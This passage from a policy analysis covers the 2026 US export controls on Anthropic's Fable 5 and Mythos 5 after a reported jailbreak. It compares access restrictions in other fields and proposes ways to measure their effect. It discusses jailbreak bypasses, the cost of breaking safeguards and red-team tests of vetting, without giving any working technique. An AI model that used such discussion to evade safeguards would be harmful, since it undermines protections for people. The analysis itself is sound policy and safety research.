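The comparison also shows only that other models could match what Amazon's researchers obtained. A more ambitious attacker might have used the same technique on harder targets. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos-class models, but officials quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* believed it had unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. A White House official told Politico that the administration had asked the NSA to check Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof", but outsiders could not examine the NSA's check.

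Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. She considers what the model did to be ordinary defensive work. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research and also found no risk beyond those that other public models already posed. Both are more independent than Anthropic, although Moussouris relied on the company for her copy of the report.

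CAISI's view is further evidence against the government's original concern. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers tested the safeguards used before and after the incident and agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. This is the company's account, and strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw. But it is awkward for the department, given what Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export control bureau, told a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that he said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When asked who did such analysis, he named CAISI.

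### The case for acting quickly

Officials did not have all this evidence on 12 June. They had a warning about the system from a company that knew Anthropic's models well, and Anthropic itself had described the system's underlying hacking skills as too dangerous for general release. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if users could easily bypass Fable's safeguards, the risk might be large enough to justify intervention. A short pause for testing also does relatively little harm, because a hosted model can come back online as soon as the concern proves mistaken.

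In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Mowshowitz agrees with the critics that there was no real jailbreak but still thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable down.

This reasoning supports suspending Fable 5 long enough to test the reported bypass. It gives less support to a worldwide nationality rule with no stated end date, or to cutting off the vetted defenders using Mythos 5.

### What defenders lost

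More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter on 14 June asking the government to lift the controls, and the number of signatories later passed 100. They wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", SC Media reported. Moussouris noted that her colleagues had signed without reading Amazon's report, so the number of signatures is better evidence of how much they valued the models than of what the jailbreak could do. Stamos said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order.

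The experts argued that attackers had good substitutes for the models and that defenders suffered without them. Each claim weakens the other, because a hospital's security team could use GPT-5.5 as easily as an attacker could. If Fable 5 added little for attackers, losing it for 18 days should not have hurt defenders much either.

The argument is stronger for Mythos 5. Its approved users were defenders who could ask for help that Fable 5 would refuse, and few attackers could have had the same access. So suspending it mainly took a capability away from the people Anthropic had chosen to protect important software. Defenders also follow rules that criminals ignore. For example, a bank may forbid its staff to put confidential code into a Chinese company's model.

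### A stricter classifier

Anthropic trained a new safeguard classifier before Fable 5 returned. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. That figure doesn't measure how often the classifier would stop other techniques.

The new classifier may prevent very little harm even when it works. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration, so a blocked user may get an equally useful answer from that weaker model. Anthropic also says the reported behaviour falls within a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests, which it blocks to be more certain of catching dangerous ones. Restoring that margin could make it harder for attackers to progress to more dangerous requests, but Anthropic has not reported testing this.

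Anthropic acknowledges that, since the change, the classifier flags more of honest users' harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though it did not say how many more. Its later guide to the safeguards lists debugging and fixing simple flaws among the benign activities that its classifiers are not meant to block. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that these tasks are defenders' daily work, and that most of the organisations affected will never qualify for Mythos.

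### From voluntary to expected

Anthropic also made new commitments to the government. It will give officials expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, and its staff will help officials test them. It will also notify officials of significant jailbreaks, share its threat reports with them before publication, and provide computing power for joint research. Anthropic and other companies also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

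It isn't clear which of these steps persuaded the government. Lutnick cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, but Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that officials had not specified what changed their minds. Other developers therefore couldn't tell how to avoid a similar order.

Companies learned that refusing to cooperate could have consequences. Kessler told the House hearing that they now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in Trump's executive order. CEPA, an American foreign policy think tank, concluded that the controls had turned voluntary review into required oversight. OpenAI's agreement two weeks later to limit Sol fits that description, although the company also had its own reasons for a phased release. Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview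 on a test of building exploits, and OpenAI wanted to see how its new safeguards affected legitimate users.

### Did the shutdown prevent any attacks?

Nobody can tell from these 18 days whether the shutdown reduced attacks. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, too short to establish how often criminals would have used it. Anthropic later reported no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos up to August, so there are no known attacks that the shutdown could have interrupted.

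Even a real effect would be hard to see in the total number of attacks. Suppose criminals carry out an average of 100 serious AI-assisted break-ins every 18 days, and the shutdown prevented five. If the break-ins are independent, chance alone would typically move the total up or down by about ten, enough to hide a drop of five. Victims also often don't discover a break-in until weeks later, and attackers could have used exploits in June that they had saved before the shutdown.

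The effect of the shutdown is hard to separate from the effects of other changes in June, such as new patches or rival models. Anthropic suspended the models for all its customers at once, which left no similar group of would-be attackers with access to use as a comparison. The partial restoration of Mythos 5 gave some organisations access and not others, but only for a few days. The government had also chosen which organisations got access, so any difference in how often the two groups were attacked might have existed anyway.

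## What do permits and vetting in other fields show?

Fable 5 was unavailable for only eighteen days, too short a time to show any effect on attacks. Governments have restricted handguns, drug ingredients, pesticides, bank accounts and dangerous pathogens for much longer, and in some of these fields researchers have estimated how much harm the rules prevented. None of these rules is much like an AI access programme, but they offer evidence about when people who are refused something give up and when they find another way.

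### Permits to buy a handgun

American federal law requires licensed gun dealers to check a buyer's background but exempts private sellers. Some states also have permit-to-purchase laws, which bar both dealers and private sellers from selling to anyone without a permit. To get one, a buyer must apply to a public authority, often in person at a police or sheriff's office, which runs a background check before issuing the permit. Of the restrictions with measured outcomes, these laws are the closest to individual access approval, because an official decides about each person in advance.

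Much of the evidence on gun permits comes from two states. Connecticut introduced a permit law in 1995, and Missouri repealed its 1921 law in August 2007. To estimate the effect in Connecticut, researchers built a synthetic control, a weighted average of other states chosen to match Connecticut's homicide rate before the law. The estimated effect is the gap that opened between the two after the law. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* (Degli Esposti, Wiebe and colleagues, 2022) reviewed these studies. One estimated that firearm homicides fell by 40%, and a later one, with data up to 2017, estimated a 28% fall.

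The main objection to the 40% study is to its comparison. Reason's *Gun Control* points out that the synthetic Connecticut was 72% Rhode Island, which had an unusual rise in gun homicides. If that rise had nothing to do with permits, part of the 40% reflects the rise in Rhode Island rather than the effect of Connecticut's permit law. RealClearPolicy's *Did a Connecticut Gun Law Work?* (2015) notes that Connecticut also raised the minimum age for buying a handgun to 21 in the same year, so even a perfect comparison could not show that the permit alone was responsible.

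Missouri made the opposite change when it repealed its licensing law for handgun buyers. In *Effects of the repeal of Missouri's handgun purchaser licensing law on homicides* (2014), Webster and colleagues compared Missouri with the eight states that border it and estimated that the repeal had increased firearm homicides by 22% (95% confidence interval 16% to 29%). But Missouri had started with a higher firearm homicide rate than most of its neighbours, and the repeal came just before a deep recession, which may have affected more violent states differently.

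Hasegawa, Webster and Small (2019), in *Bracketing in the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design to Address Concerns about History*, tried to deal with this problem. They split the neighbouring states into those with higher firearm homicide rates than Missouri and those with lower ones, using data from 1994 to 1998 so that chance swings in the study period would not affect the split. If the recession's effect rose or fell steadily with how violent a state already was, one comparison would overstate the effect of the repeal and the other would understate it, so the true effect would lie between them.

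| Firearm homicides per 100,000 people a year | 1999–2007 | 2008–2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri | 4.7 | 6.1 | +1.4 |
| Neighbours with higher rates | 5.2 | 5.3 | +0.1 |
| Neighbours with lower rates | 2.7 | 3.2 | +0.5 |

Subtracting each group's change from Missouri's gives an effect of 0.9 to 1.3 extra deaths per 100,000 people a year, an increase of 17% to 27% (95% confidence interval 11% to 35%). Hasegawa and colleagues repeated the calculation for other states as if each had repealed a permit law on the same day as Missouri. Only two of 37 states had a larger increase than Missouri when compared with their less violent neighbours, and one of 36 when compared with their more violent neighbours.

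At the time of the repeal, Missouri also adopted a "stand your ground" law, which widened the right to kill in self-defence and could have raised homicides by itself. But 16 other states passed such laws within a few years, and only one of them had a larger increase than Missouri in either comparison.

Estimates for this single repeal still vary a lot. One synthetic control study in the review by Degli Esposti and colleagues estimated a 47% increase in firearm homicides. Williams (2018), in *Race and Gun Violence in the United States*, found a 17% increase among Black Missourians and no evidence of one among White Missourians. One researcher, Webster, worked on the 40% estimate for Connecticut and on both the original Missouri study and its re-analysis, so the agreement among those three studies is weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected teams would be.

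Siegel (2024), in *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates*, used data on 48 states from 1976 to 2022 to compare changes in homicide rates in states that adopted a law with changes at the same time in states that did not. Laws requiring a permit for every firearm were associated with 18.3% fewer firearm homicides (95% confidence interval 1.9% to 32.0%). Removing a law with that effect would raise the rate by about 22% (1 / 0.817 = 1.22), the same increase Webster and colleagues found in Missouri. Missouri's permit covered only handguns, so it was not one of the laws behind Siegel's figure. Homicides by other means did not rise, which suggests that would-be killers did not simply switch weapons.

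Siegel's other result matters more for AI companies. Laws that required a background check at every sale, but no permit, were not associated with a reduction. The estimate was a 3.7% increase, with an interval from a 5.3% fall to a 13.6% rise. Siegel suggests two reasons. Permit applicants usually have to deal with the police in person, and permit checks search state records, which are more likely to show restraining orders and convictions for minor violence. If he is right, reviewing each application may achieve much more than an automated identity check.

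Weak enforcement could also explain the difference. After Washington State began requiring checks on private sales, opponents held an "I will not comply" rally, and many county law enforcement officials in Colorado announced that they would not enforce a similar law. Degli Esposti and colleagues report that the number of background checks did not clearly rise in either state. If sellers ignored the laws, the results are weak evidence about what the checks could do.

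None of these studies is an experiment. States choose whether to require permits, and Siegel accepts that homicides may already have been falling in those that did. After reviewing 207 studies of gun policy, RAND (2026) said in January that it was more confident than before that permit laws may reduce homicides. But it still rates the evidence as "limited", according to *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026). A reduction of about a fifth is a reasonable best guess, but the true figure could be much smaller.

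### Chemicals for methamphetamine

An illegal drug's price and purity respond quickly when supplies run short, whereas homicide data take years to accumulate. In mid-1995 the US government disrupted the supply of precursors, the chemicals used to make methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) found in *The War on Drugs* that the drug's price then tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions related to amphetamines fell by 50%, admissions for treatment by 35%, and use among people under arrest by 55%.

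The market then recovered. The price returned to its original level within four months, and purity and hospital admissions were close to their original levels within eighteen. The restriction achieved its immediate aim and kept many people out of hospital, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence that it substantially reduced property or violent crime, even while the drug was scarce.

Later rules targeted small producers, who extracted a precursor from cold medicine. States began to limit over-the-counter sales in 2004, and a federal law followed in 2006. In *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) used the different start dates of state laws to estimate that the rules cut the number of laboratories in a state by 36%. Some lawmakers went further and required a prescription. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker found that this also reduced the number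 of small laboratories, but found no evidence that it changed the drug's price. They concluded that production may have moved out of state and that total use was unlikely to change much.

National figures are consistent with this. The Bureau of Justice Assistance (2019) describes a long-term shift in production away from small American laboratories, starting in the mid-2000s. *Oxytocin, a Novel Treatment for Methamphetamine Use Disorder*, a medical review, reports that methamphetamine use declined for a few years after the limits and then rose by 195% between 2010 and 2018. There is no comparison group for that trend, so use might have risen even faster without the limits. But judging the policy by the number of laboratories closed would have greatly overestimated its effect. Counting the accounts an AI company bans could also overstate the effect of the bans if the users move to another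 model.

Drug makers can also switch to different precursors. Midgette and Reuter (2024) list the wide range of substitutes as one reason synthetic drugs are so hard to control.

### Pesticides in Sri Lanka

The clearest success comes from public health. According to *Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka*, pesticide poisoning was the country's most common means of suicide for decades, and three products caused 75% of the deaths among hospital patients in one large study. The government phased out all three between 2008 and 2011, banning them for everyone rather than trying to judge who might be at risk.

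*Suicide prevention through means restriction* uses police records to compare the suicide rate after the bans with the rate predicted from the 2001 to 2010 trend. In 2015, the pesticide suicide rate was 49% of the expected rate (95% confidence interval 40% to 62%), or about 937 fewer deaths than expected that year.

Restricting one method could have led people to use another. Between 2011 and 2015, the pesticide suicide rate fell from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000 people, while the rate for all other methods rose from 9.9 to 10.1. Even if the bans caused all of that rise, switching methods would have offset only about 5% of the fall in pesticide suicides.

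The study has no comparison country, so something else that changed in those years, most obviously medical care, could explain part of the fall. *Case fatality of agricultural pesticides after self-poisoning in Sri Lanka*, which followed hospital patients, attributes the fall in deaths to the bans but also reports that patients became more likely to survive poisoning by most of the individual pesticides. Better treatment probably explains some of the fall, but it would not explain why so many of the deaths had involved so few products.

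Farmers had good alternatives to the banned products. The hospital study found that pesticides with similar agricultural uses differed greatly in how often they killed people, and many killed fewer than 5% of the patients who took them. After the bans, a farmer could switch to another product and still protect a crop, and a person in crisis who took that product was much more likely to survive.

### Checking bank customers

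Banks in most countries must verify their customers' identities, watch for unusual transactions and report suspicious ones. These rules against money laundering (disguising criminal profits) are the largest existing system for vetting customers one by one. Because banks provide an ongoing service, their rules are a closer comparison for hosted AI models than rules on gun sales are.

*Anti-money laundering* (2020), by the policy researcher Ronald Pol, estimates that the rules reduce criminal finances by less than 0.1%, and that companies spend more than $100 on compliance for each $1 of criminal money that authorities recover. Official estimates cited by the news site interest.co.nz are also low. The United Nations estimated in 2011 that authorities intercept 0.2% of criminal funds worldwide, and the police agency Europol estimated 1.1% for Europe in 2016.

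These percentages measure confiscated money, not crime prevented. If a drug dealer gives up because no bank will take the cash, there is nothing to confiscate, so the interception rate doesn't capture the rules' effect. The rates also depend on a guess at the total amount of criminal money. In ACC Docket's *“Almost Completely Ineffective” Money Laundering Regulations*, Pol defends the rate as a useful stand-in for outcomes that are difficult to measure directly. He found rates between 0.1% and 3.3% in every country he examined, with no material difference between countries whose rules covered professionals and those whose rules didn't. That comparison is some evidence that adding more gatekeepers achieves little, though it can't rule out that they prevent some crimes.

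Ferwerda (2018) asked policymakers, practitioners and prosecutors across the European Union what anti-money-laundering rules are for, and they disagreed. Some wanted to reduce money laundering, and others to fight drug crime, confiscate assets or catch tax evaders. Another answer was compliance with the 40 recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards in this field, and a country could fully meet that goal without preventing any crime.

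The same could happen to AI companies' approval programmes. A company can easily count the passports it has checked and the security forms its customers have signed. If a regulator asks for those numbers because they are available, the company will have a reason to improve them whether or not they are related to attacks.

### Approving people who handle pathogens

Anyone who wants to work with certain dangerous pathogens and toxins in the United States needs individual approval. This is meant to keep the materials away from people who might intend to misuse them, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments* (2013). The FBI searches its records for anything that legally disqualifies the applicant, but this search, like the AI companies' checks, can't establish intent.

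Very few people fail the Federal Select Agent Program's vetting. It denied access to 16 people in 2022, 17 in 2023 and 18 in 2024, when it had 8,902 active assessments. That is about one denial a year for every 500 active assessments. Many of those assessments date from earlier years, so the share of new applicants who fail must be higher.

Such a low number could mean that the check deters unsuitable people from applying, that there are hardly any unsuitable people, or that dangerous insiders like the 2001 anthrax attacker can pass it. The programme reports that registered laboratories mostly follow the rules and that no incident in 2024 posed a significant risk to the public or to agriculture. This record covers laboratory safety and doesn't show how many deliberate attacks the vetting prevented.

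The absence of attacks wouldn't show whether vetting works either. Suppose vetting halves the rate of biological attacks by laboratory staff, from one every 20 years to one every 40. A decade without any attack would be likely in both cases, with a probability of 78% with vetting and 61% without it.

Testers can check the screening of synthetic DNA orders more directly, by submitting orders that a company should refuse and counting how many get through. These tests have generally found that screening catches plain orders for well-known dangerous sequences more reliably than disguised ones, and that some companies screen better than others. In some cases, software updates have greatly reduced the weakness with disguised orders after testers reported it.

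A test like this has an advantage over the pathogen programme's count of denials because the testers know which orders were dangerous. But it still measures only detection. A real attacker might try a second company after the first refused, or fail in the laboratory even with the right DNA.

### What the successes had in common

The restrictions that worked best met some of these four conditions: people had few substitutes for the restricted item, many of the people affected were impulsive or had few resources, the item was a physical good that is hard to copy, and someone enforced the rule whenever the item changed hands. The table gives a rough judgement of how far each case meets them.

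| | Few substitutes for harmful use | Impulsive or poorly resourced users | Hard to copy | Enforced at each transfer | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handgun permits | Partly | Often | Yes | Varies by state | Probably moderate |
| Drug precursors | For some months | Small producers only | Yes | Partly | Large but temporary |
| Pesticide bans | Yes | Often | Yes | Yes | Large |
| Bank checks | No | Rarely | No | Partly | Apparently small |
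| Pathogen vetting | Partly | Rarely | No | Yes | Unknown |
| Hosted AI models | For some months | Some | Weights yes, answers no | By each developer | Unknown |
| Open-weight AI models | No | Some | No | No | Unknown |

Four or five cases are too few to show which condition matters most, and they differ in many other ways. But they suggest what to look for when comparing AI models.

Restrictions work better when there are few substitutes. Open-weight models trail the best hosted models on hacking by several months, so restricting a new hosted model resembles the disruption of methamphetamine supplies in 1995. The restriction may have a large effect until attackers adapt. Restricting an open-weight model does much less if a similar one is already available.

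In Sri Lanka, farmers had better substitutes than the people at risk. With AI, thieves can easily have better substitutes than defenders, because a thief will use a Chinese open-weight model that a bank forbids its staff to use. Products that return only a finished patch are closer to the Sri Lankan case, because they help defenders much more than thieves.

A delay can stop someone who acts on a passing impulse. Napoletano reports that RAND found moderate evidence that waiting periods, which delay gun purchases without prohibiting them, reduce firearm suicides and total homicides. Some AI misuse is probably impulsive too. A teenager who wants a fake sexual image of a classmate may lose interest if the first few models refuse.

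Ransomware gangs are more like drug producers, with a steady income to protect and time to find another supplier. Biological attacks would take weeks or months of work, so the attacker's intention would outlast a delay of a few days. An attacker with little money or skill might still fail if they can't get access to a hosted model, but with an open-weight model the main obstacle is setting it up.

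A handgun is a physical good that is hard to copy, so a dealer who wrongly sells one has armed one person. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can give identical copies to everyone else at almost no cost. Pathogens are the closest physical equivalent because a stolen sample can grow, so governments control the sample itself as well as the people who handle it.

A hosted model is easier to control than a gun in that its weights stay with the developer, but harder in that users can copy and share its answers, including working exploits.

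The Missouri permit law applied to dealers and private sellers alike. Anthropic's approval programme applies only to Anthropic's customers, as if one gun shop required a permit and the shop next door did not. The evidence on permit laws is therefore more relevant to a rule that covers every developer than to one company's policy. Even a state law has limited reach, because guns can be bought in other states. *Association of State-Level Firearm-Related Deaths With Firearm Laws in Neighboring States* (Liu, Siegel and Sen, 2022) found that permit laws were also associated with fewer gun deaths in nearby states, which would make sense if guns cross borders. Open-weight models can be sent across borders in minutes, so a country that restricts them cannot rely on its distance from countries that do not.

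### Where the comparisons fail

A developer that hosts its model can monitor every request it keeps a record of and close a customer's account, while a seller of guns or other physical goods cannot see what a customer does after the sale. The permit studies may therefore underestimate what approval combined with monitoring could achieve. But banks can also monitor their customers, and the poor interception rates show that monitoring transactions doesn't guarantee finding the criminal ones.

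The size of the harm also changes what counts as success. If a permit law cuts firearm homicides by 18%, it saves many lives every year. A measure that cut the chance of an engineered pandemic by 18% would be valuable too, but most of the risk would remain, and one failure could kill more people than all the successes had saved. Average effects on common crimes are therefore a better guide to how well restrictions would reduce AI-assisted fraud and extortion than to how well they would prevent catastrophes.

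Finally, AI capabilities change much faster than guns do. Missouri's handguns were about as deadly in 2016 as in 1999, so researchers could compare the two periods. AI models improve every few months, so a closer comparison is Sri Lanka's longer history, in which the country banned one pesticide after another as each became common in self-harm. *Emerging pesticides responsible for suicide in rural Sri Lanka following the 2008–2014 pesticide bans* cites an estimate that the country's suicide rate has fallen by 70% since 1995. Developers can likewise restrict each new hosted model. But Sri Lanka could also take older pesticides off the market, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

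## How could the effect of an access restriction be measured?

Researchers could estimate the effect of Missouri's permit law because they had years of homicide figures from before and after its repeal, and neighbouring states for comparison. AI companies have published no comparable data about their access restrictions. Anyone evaluating one has to first define the effect they want to measure, then estimate it from separate pieces of evidence.

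### Harm averted

The harm a restriction averts is the harm that would have happened without it, minus the harm that happens with it. Nobody can observe both, but researchers can study the parts of the difference separately. For each type of attacker, they multiply four terms. They then add up the results for all types and subtract the harm that follows when defenders lose access:

harm averted = Σ [*N* × *b* × (*p*ᵣ − *p*ₛ) × *H*] − *D*

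- *N* is the number of attempts a year that attackers of this type would make with the model if nothing restricted it. Police records and developers' logs give a minimum, since they leave out attempts that nobody noticed.
- *b* is the share of those attempts that the restriction blocks, after counting jailbreaks, borrowed accounts and false identities. Testers can estimate it by trying to get past the safeguards and the vetting.
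- *p*ᵣ is the attackers' chance of success with the restricted model. Trials with human participants and simulated attacks can provide it.
- *p*ₛ is their chance of success with the best substitute. Researchers can get it by repeating the same tests with other models.
- *H* is the average harm from a success. Insurance claims and incident reports cover common crimes, but for an engineered pandemic there are only models and expert judgement.
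- *D* is defence forgone, the harm that defenders would have prevented with the model but didn't because the restriction blocked or delayed them. Records of when organisations patched their software are one source.

The AI Safety Institute (AISI's name until February 2025) defined its human uplift evaluations as comparisons with existing tools such as internet search. Estimating *p*ₛ requires a comparison with a stronger tool, such as GLM-5.3 for an attacker who can't get Mythos 5.2.

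Defenders have substitutes too, and *D* should count only what they lose after switching. Tests of false refusals can help estimate *D*. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores models on refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. But a refusal rate counts lost answers, so an analyst would still have to find out how many flaws stayed unfixed as a result. The loss also depends on timing. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage that may not last. If that is right, a month's delay now does more damage than it would later.

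### What a better substitute does to the result

The table uses invented numbers to calculate the first part of the formula, the number of successful attacks averted per year. It leaves out harm per success and defence forgone for now.

| Attackers | Attempts | Share blocked | Success with restricted model | Success with best substitute | Successes averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skill, weak substitute | 200 | 80% | 5% | 2% | 4.8 |
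| Low-skill, strong substitute | 200 | 80% | 5% | 4.5% | 0.8 |
| State-backed | 20 | 20% | 40% | 35% | 0.2 |

In the first row, the rule blocks 160 attempts. These would have produced 8 successes with the restricted model but produce 3.2 with the substitute, so the rule averts 4.8. When someone publishes a better substitute, the rule still blocks 160 attempts, but they produce 7.2 successes, so it averts only 0.8. The rule averts even fewer successes by the state-backed teams, because it blocks only four of their attempts and they do nearly as well without the model.

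The gap between the two success rates matters most in this example. If the company blocked every low-skill attempt instead of 80%, it would avert another 1.2 successes with the weak substitute and another 0.2 with the strong one. The arrival of the strong substitute reduces the number of successes averted by 4. A small gap is also hard to measure. An error of half a percentage point in either success rate would change the result for the weak substitute by a sixth, but it could double the result for the strong one or reduce it to zero.

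The harm done per success can still change which attackers account for most of the harm the rule averts. With the weak substitute, the rule averts 24 low-skill successes for every state-backed one, so state-backed attacks account for most of that harm only if each does more than 24 times as much harm as a low-skill attack. With the strong substitute, the threshold is four times.

An access restriction can cause more attacks than it prevents if it also hinders defenders. Suppose every successful attack does the same harm, and the restriction stops defenders from preventing 1.5 attacks a year. The restriction then prevents a net 3.5 attacks a year if attackers have the weak substitute for the restricted capability, but adds a net 0.5 attacks a year if they have the strong one.

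The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that every blocked attacker moves to the best substitute, when some will give up. If a quarter of the 160 gave up even with the strong substitute available, the rule would avert 2.6 successes instead of 0.8, and the 40 people who quit would account for most of the 2.6. Researchers therefore need to know what blocked people do next and how good the substitutes are.

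### Assigning people to tiers at random

A randomised trial is the most direct way to measure the gap. Researchers could recruit people with different levels of skill and assign each to the vetted version of a model, the safeguarded public version, or the best open-weight model. Everyone would attack the same simulated network. The public version belongs in the trial because it may be the best substitute for someone who can't get approval.

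Detecting a small difference in success rates takes a large trial. Researchers would need about 590 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 5% and 2%, at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates were 5% and 4.5%, they would need about 28,000 in each group. The largest public trial of uplift in a biology laboratory had 153 participants in total.

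Researchers can learn more from a small trial by recording how far each person gets and how long each step takes. They can also test AI agents working alone, which is much easier to repeat thousands of times, but that measures what the model can do without a person's help. Neither method fully solves the problem that volunteers are not criminals. A volunteer may give up sooner than an extortionist who expects to be paid, and won't have stolen passwords to start with. For dangerous biology, participants have to work on harmless substitutes, so researchers must also guess how well the results carry over to the dangerous work.

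A similar trial could measure how much defensive work is lost when access is restricted. When a programme has more qualified applicants than it can process, as Anthropic's Red Team tier did in autumn 2026, the company could choose by lottery who gets access first. It could then compare how many serious flaws the early and late groups fixed over the same months. The lottery wouldn't give the model to less trustworthy users, because it would include only applicants the company had already judged suitable, and some of them would have to wait anyway.

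### Sending in false applicants

A company can test its vetting process by authorising people to apply under false pretences and counting how many get access. Reviewers shouldn't know which applications are tests. The testers should also vary their effort, since a catch rate is hard to interpret without knowing what kinds of deception were caught. One group might submit a forged document, another set up a small security firm, and a third recruit a certified professional with a real record.

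The results would replace the invented catch rates that calculations about vetting now have to use, although they would be imprecise. If none of 60 test applicants got in, the true admission rate for applicants like them could still be as high as about 5%. Testers who do get in should then misuse the model against simulated targets, so that the company learns how long its monitoring takes to detect the misuse.

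Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe a related exercise, in which a separate team tries to get around identity checks so that the developer can estimate how much time an attacker loses to a ban. They would have experts adjust the results, because testers cannot legally use some of the methods available to criminals. Buying a stolen identity is one such method. The adjustment may be large, because the illegal methods could be the easiest.

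Test applications can't show how many real attackers apply, or what the rejected ones do afterwards. A vetting process could catch every false applicant and still prevent no harm if real attackers never apply.

### Staggered rollouts

Companies rarely give everyone access on the same day, so those who get it early can be compared with those still waiting. Suppose a developer gives one group of hospitals access to a model in January and a similar group access in July. In June, it compares how many known serious flaws each group has left. If the average per hospital has fallen from 40 to 22 in the early group and from 42 to 36 in the late group, the early group improved by 18 and the late group improved by 6 without the model. The estimated effect of access is therefore 12 fewer flaws per hospital.

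This subtraction assumes that the two groups would otherwise have improved at the same rate. That is unlikely if the developer chose the best-run hospitals first, and much more plausible if it chose them by lottery. The comparison will also understate the benefit if early users find flaws in software that both groups run, because the late hospitals can install the patch too once the software's maker publishes it.

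A staggered rollout is much less useful for measuring attacks. A thief who can't use a model in Germany can get help from someone who uses it in Canada, and the victim may live in neither country. So even if the German restriction worked, comparing German and Canadian victims would reveal little about its effect.

### What attackers would pay

Criminals buy and sell accounts, and their prices contain information about the gap between a restricted model and its substitutes. A rational buyer should pay no more for one attempt with the restricted model than the extra money it is likely to bring in:

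highest price = (*p*ᵣ − *p*ₛ) × value of a success to the attacker

An extortionist who expects $100,000 from a success would pay up to $3,000 for access that raises the chance of success from 2% to 5%. If a substitute offers a 4.5% chance, access is worth at most $500. Researchers who track the price gap between approved and ordinary accounts might notice that drop before anyone runs a new trial.

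The price of leaked approved accounts would fall if a better substitute became available or if more accounts leaked. Either would mean that the restriction is preventing less harm, but they need different responses. A rising price is harder to interpret, because the checks may have improved or more people may want to attack. Markets for these accounts may also be small and full of fraud, and some sellers won't have any accounts to sell.

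Jailbreaks also have prices, and Clymer and colleagues suggest that a developer buy them on black markets when the price falls to what an untrained attacker might conceivably spend. This would show the developer what attackers can get and let it fix the weakness, but it would also pay criminals to find more jailbreaks.

Testers can measure the cost of defeating safeguards without waiting for market prices. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, July 2026) compared four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on two models held, and those on the other two broke for under $300 each. That might discourage a curious teenager, but a ransomware gang could easily afford it, so a developer needs to compare the result with each type of attacker's budget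 and with the cost of running an open-weight model.

Other tests report a failure rate. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that a model's safeguards will break in one attempt. For chemical weapons, it gives 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Attackers can try again, so the share who succeed could be higher. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one break would be 44% for Neon and 13% for Astra. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker learns from failures and a developer may close the account after a few.

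### Counting bans and blocked requests

Developers can easily count the accounts they have banned and the requests they have blocked, but these counts measure activity rather than harm averted. A ban averts harm only if the user would have caused some and then causes less because of the ban. A thousand bans avert nothing if all thousand users carry on just as effectively with another model.

The number of banned accounts can rise even as a restriction becomes less effective. Suppose attackers open 500 accounts in one year and the developer catches 90% of them, so it bans 450 and misses 50. The next year they open 1,000 and the developer catches half, so it bans 500 and misses 500. Bans have risen by 11%, while undetected accounts have grown tenfold. One person who opens twenty accounts can also add twenty bans to the total, and a programme that deterred every attacker would record no bans.

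Counting blocked requests has the same weaknesses, and a developer can also raise the number by blocking more honest users. On Fable 5, the number would have risen after Anthropic introduced its stricter classifier in July, even if no attacker had ever used the model.

Threat reports are more informative than ban counts because they describe what particular attackers did. They can show that a type of attacker exists, which models it uses and which steps the models helped with. If several developers pooled their evidence, they could also check whether a group banned by one had turned up at another, which ban counts can't show. But none of them would see an attacker who had moved to an open-weight model on private hardware. Companies also choose which cases to publish, so a rise in reports from one year to the next doesn't mean that attacks have increased.

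### Too few attacks to count

Counting severe attacks before and after a restriction is an unreliable way to measure its effect, because these attacks are rare enough for chance to hide a large effect. Suppose a restriction halves their true rate from four a year to two. There would still be a 27% chance that the year after the restriction had at least as many attacks as the year before. If the restriction did nothing and the rate stayed at four, there would still be a 24% chance of two or fewer attacks in a year.

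Statisticians can calculate how long they would have to wait. For a standard test with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, if attacks are independent, the number of years needed on each side is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² / [2 × (√4 − √2)²] ≈ 11.4

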